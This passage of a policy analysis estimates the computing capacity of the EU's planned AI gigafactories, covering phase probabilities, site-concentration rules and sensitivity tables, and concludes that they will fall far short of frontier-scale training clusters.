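The second phase can start once the EU has money for it, in 2028 at the earliest. The operator then has up to 12 months to expand. If the expansion begins when phase 1 opens, it will finish around September 2029.

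Hyperion is projected to have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. If the record grows 2.3 to 3.3 times a year from there, it will reach 6.4–8.2 million in September 2028 and 15–27 million a year later. The top of that last range looks too high, since 27 million H100e would need almost 11 GW of Rubins on one site. The table therefore also compares each phase with Hyperion.

| Large gigafactory with Rubins | H100e | Share of Colossus 2 today | Share of Hyperion in January 2028 | Share of the record at opening |
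|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 minimum, September 2028 | 49,000 | 3% | 1% | 0.6–0.8% |
| Phase 2 minimum, September 2029 | 122,000 | 8% | 3% | 0.4–0.8% |
| Base case, September 2029 | 320,000 | 22% | 9% | 1.2–2.2% |

The base-case gigafactory would fall short of the one-third minimum for frontier scale even if it opened today, and would fall far short by 2029.

### The chance that phase 2 happens

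All the capacities so far assume that the consortium builds the whole site. A large gigafactory that wins a contract might have a 50% chance of opening its first phase on time, between the 40% suggested earlier for a project with permits and the 65% for one with signed financing and visible construction.

The second phase has more conditions. EuroHPC JU lists a new EU budget, a successor to EuroHPC JU, a financing decision and available funds. If each is 90% likely once the previous ones are in place, the chance of all four is 66%. The operator must also have met its phase 1 obligations and must finish the expansion within a year. So 50% is a reasonable guess for the chance of phase 2 if phase 1 happens. The chance could be higher if investors are willing to expand without the EU's money.

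```
phase 1             =  0.5 × 49,000                     =  24,000 H100e
phase 2             =  0.5 × 0.5 × (320,000 − 49,000)   =  68,000 H100e
expected capacity                                       =  92,000 H100e
```

The expected capacity is 29% of the full site and 6% of Colossus 2. The site has a 50% chance of not opening on time, a 25% chance of stopping at phase 1 and a 25% chance of reaching 320,000 H100e. If the chance of opening on time and the chance of then reaching full size are both 0.7 instead of 0.5, the expected capacity rises to 167,000 H100e. If both are 0.3, it falls to 39,000. These guesses matter a lot for a forecast of Europe's total computing, but they don't affect whether the site is frontier-scale, because even the finished site is too small.

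### One connected site and one main user

The tender allows a consortium to spread a gigafactory over several sites in one or more countries. A large project needs a total of 100,000 on the index, but only 75,000 of that must be at one site. If the chips are Rubins, 75,000 on the index is about 91,000 H100e, or 6% of Colossus 2.

The scoring rules give consortia little reason to concentrate their chips. In a multi-country bid, EuroHPC JU adds together all publicly funded sites that have at least 75,000 on the index. The base case could be split into three sites of about 107,000 H100e each and still get full marks for size. Bids that cover several countries can also earn more points for their impact on Europe. Even so, Nokia's consortium, which covers Estonia, Finland and Latvia, plans to build its gigafactory in one place, beside the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, according to Lockwood.

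The rules require very fast fibre links between a full-size site and any smaller one that supports it, but set no minimum speed. They describe the smaller site's role as backup, workload sharing or specialised processing, which doesn't amount to joint training. The chips don't all have to be the same type either. Unless a bidder promises more than the rules require, an analyst should calculate the frontier ratio from the largest site alone.

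A single company could still rent most of a site. EuroHPC JU allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to become anchor customers and manage their own part of the capacity. Open Future points out that a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on those companies would then rely on them for income. Bidders must show how they will widen their customer base over time, so a site that opens with one dominant user should have more users later.

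Public bodies are less likely to be the main user. They would cover at most about a fifth of a site's annual cost, and for large sites, 40% of the computing time they buy at first is for ready-made AI services. The contract allows them to request their computing in one block for "exceptionally heavy workloads", such as training a large model. A fifth of the annual capacity, delivered as a single block, would give them the entire site for about ten weeks a year. But the operator only has to make its best effort to provide the block, and other customers will also have contracts.

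### Which input matters most

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the others stay at the base case. It gives each result as a percentage of the projected record for September 2029, using the lower of the two projections, 14.8 million H100e. The base case is 2.2%.

| Input | Range | Frontier ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster used for comparison | 27 million H100e in 2029, or Colossus 2 today | 1.2–22% |
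| Phases completed | Phase 1 minimum only, or both phases | 0.3–2.2% |
| Largest user's share | 20–100% | 0.4–2.2% |
| Capacity on the largest site | 91,000–320,000 H100e | 0.6–2.2% |
| Chip efficiency | GB200, or the chips Epoch AI expects at Google's Omaha campus in 2028 | 1.2–4.3% |
| Investment | €4–8.6 billion | 1.7–3.7% |
| Cost per gigawatt of IT power | $50–38 billion | 1.9–2.6% |

The choice of comparison changes the ratio about 19-fold, far more than anything else does. Comparing a site due in 2029 with the largest one running in 2026 makes it look ten times closer to the frontier than even the lower projection implies. The cost per gigawatt affects the ratio least, although it takes the most work to estimate.

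None of these changes would reverse the result, nor would combining the most favourable assumptions about the site. With €8.6 billion and the most efficient chips in the table, a single site would have 1.1 million H100e, or 7% of the 2029 record. It would need about 2 GW and €77 billion to reach a third of that record with Rubins. Spending the programme's whole €30 billion on one site would buy 1.9 million H100e, which is more than Colossus 2 has today but only 13% of that record.

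### What the sites could do without being frontier-scale

Supporters of the gigafactories could reply that matching the largest American site is the wrong test. A site with 320,000 H100e would be very useful for inference, experiments and smaller models. It could complete about 20 GPT-4-sized training runs a month. It would also have about three times the capacity xAI probably used to train Grok 4, so a European developer could train a strong model there, though not one of the largest of 2029.

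The seven projects would also greatly increase Europe's total capacity. If they all reach their required power, they will have a combined 930 MW, almost as much as the 1,074 MW in Winer's count of EU AI data centres for the end of 2026. Sieker argues that many companies, start-ups and universities need more computing than the EU's existing AI factories can supply, though each needs much less than a leading AI developer. For example, a hospital network training a diagnostic model on patient records does not need a million chips.

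This is a good argument for building the sites, but it doesn't support EuroHPC JU's claim that they would enable "large-scale frontier AI training". On these figures, they almost certainly won't. If the real aim is to serve many smaller users, the size of the largest site matters much less than price, support and how much of the capacity customers use. The requirement to put 75,000 H100-equivalents in one place is also harder to justify, because most of those users' work doesn't need all that capacity at one site.

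The reply also depends on finding enough customers. Open Future describes the programme as a bet that European demand will grow and require computing of this kind and scale. Telekom's quick success in Munich is encouraging, but a large gigafactory would need customers for several times as much capacity.
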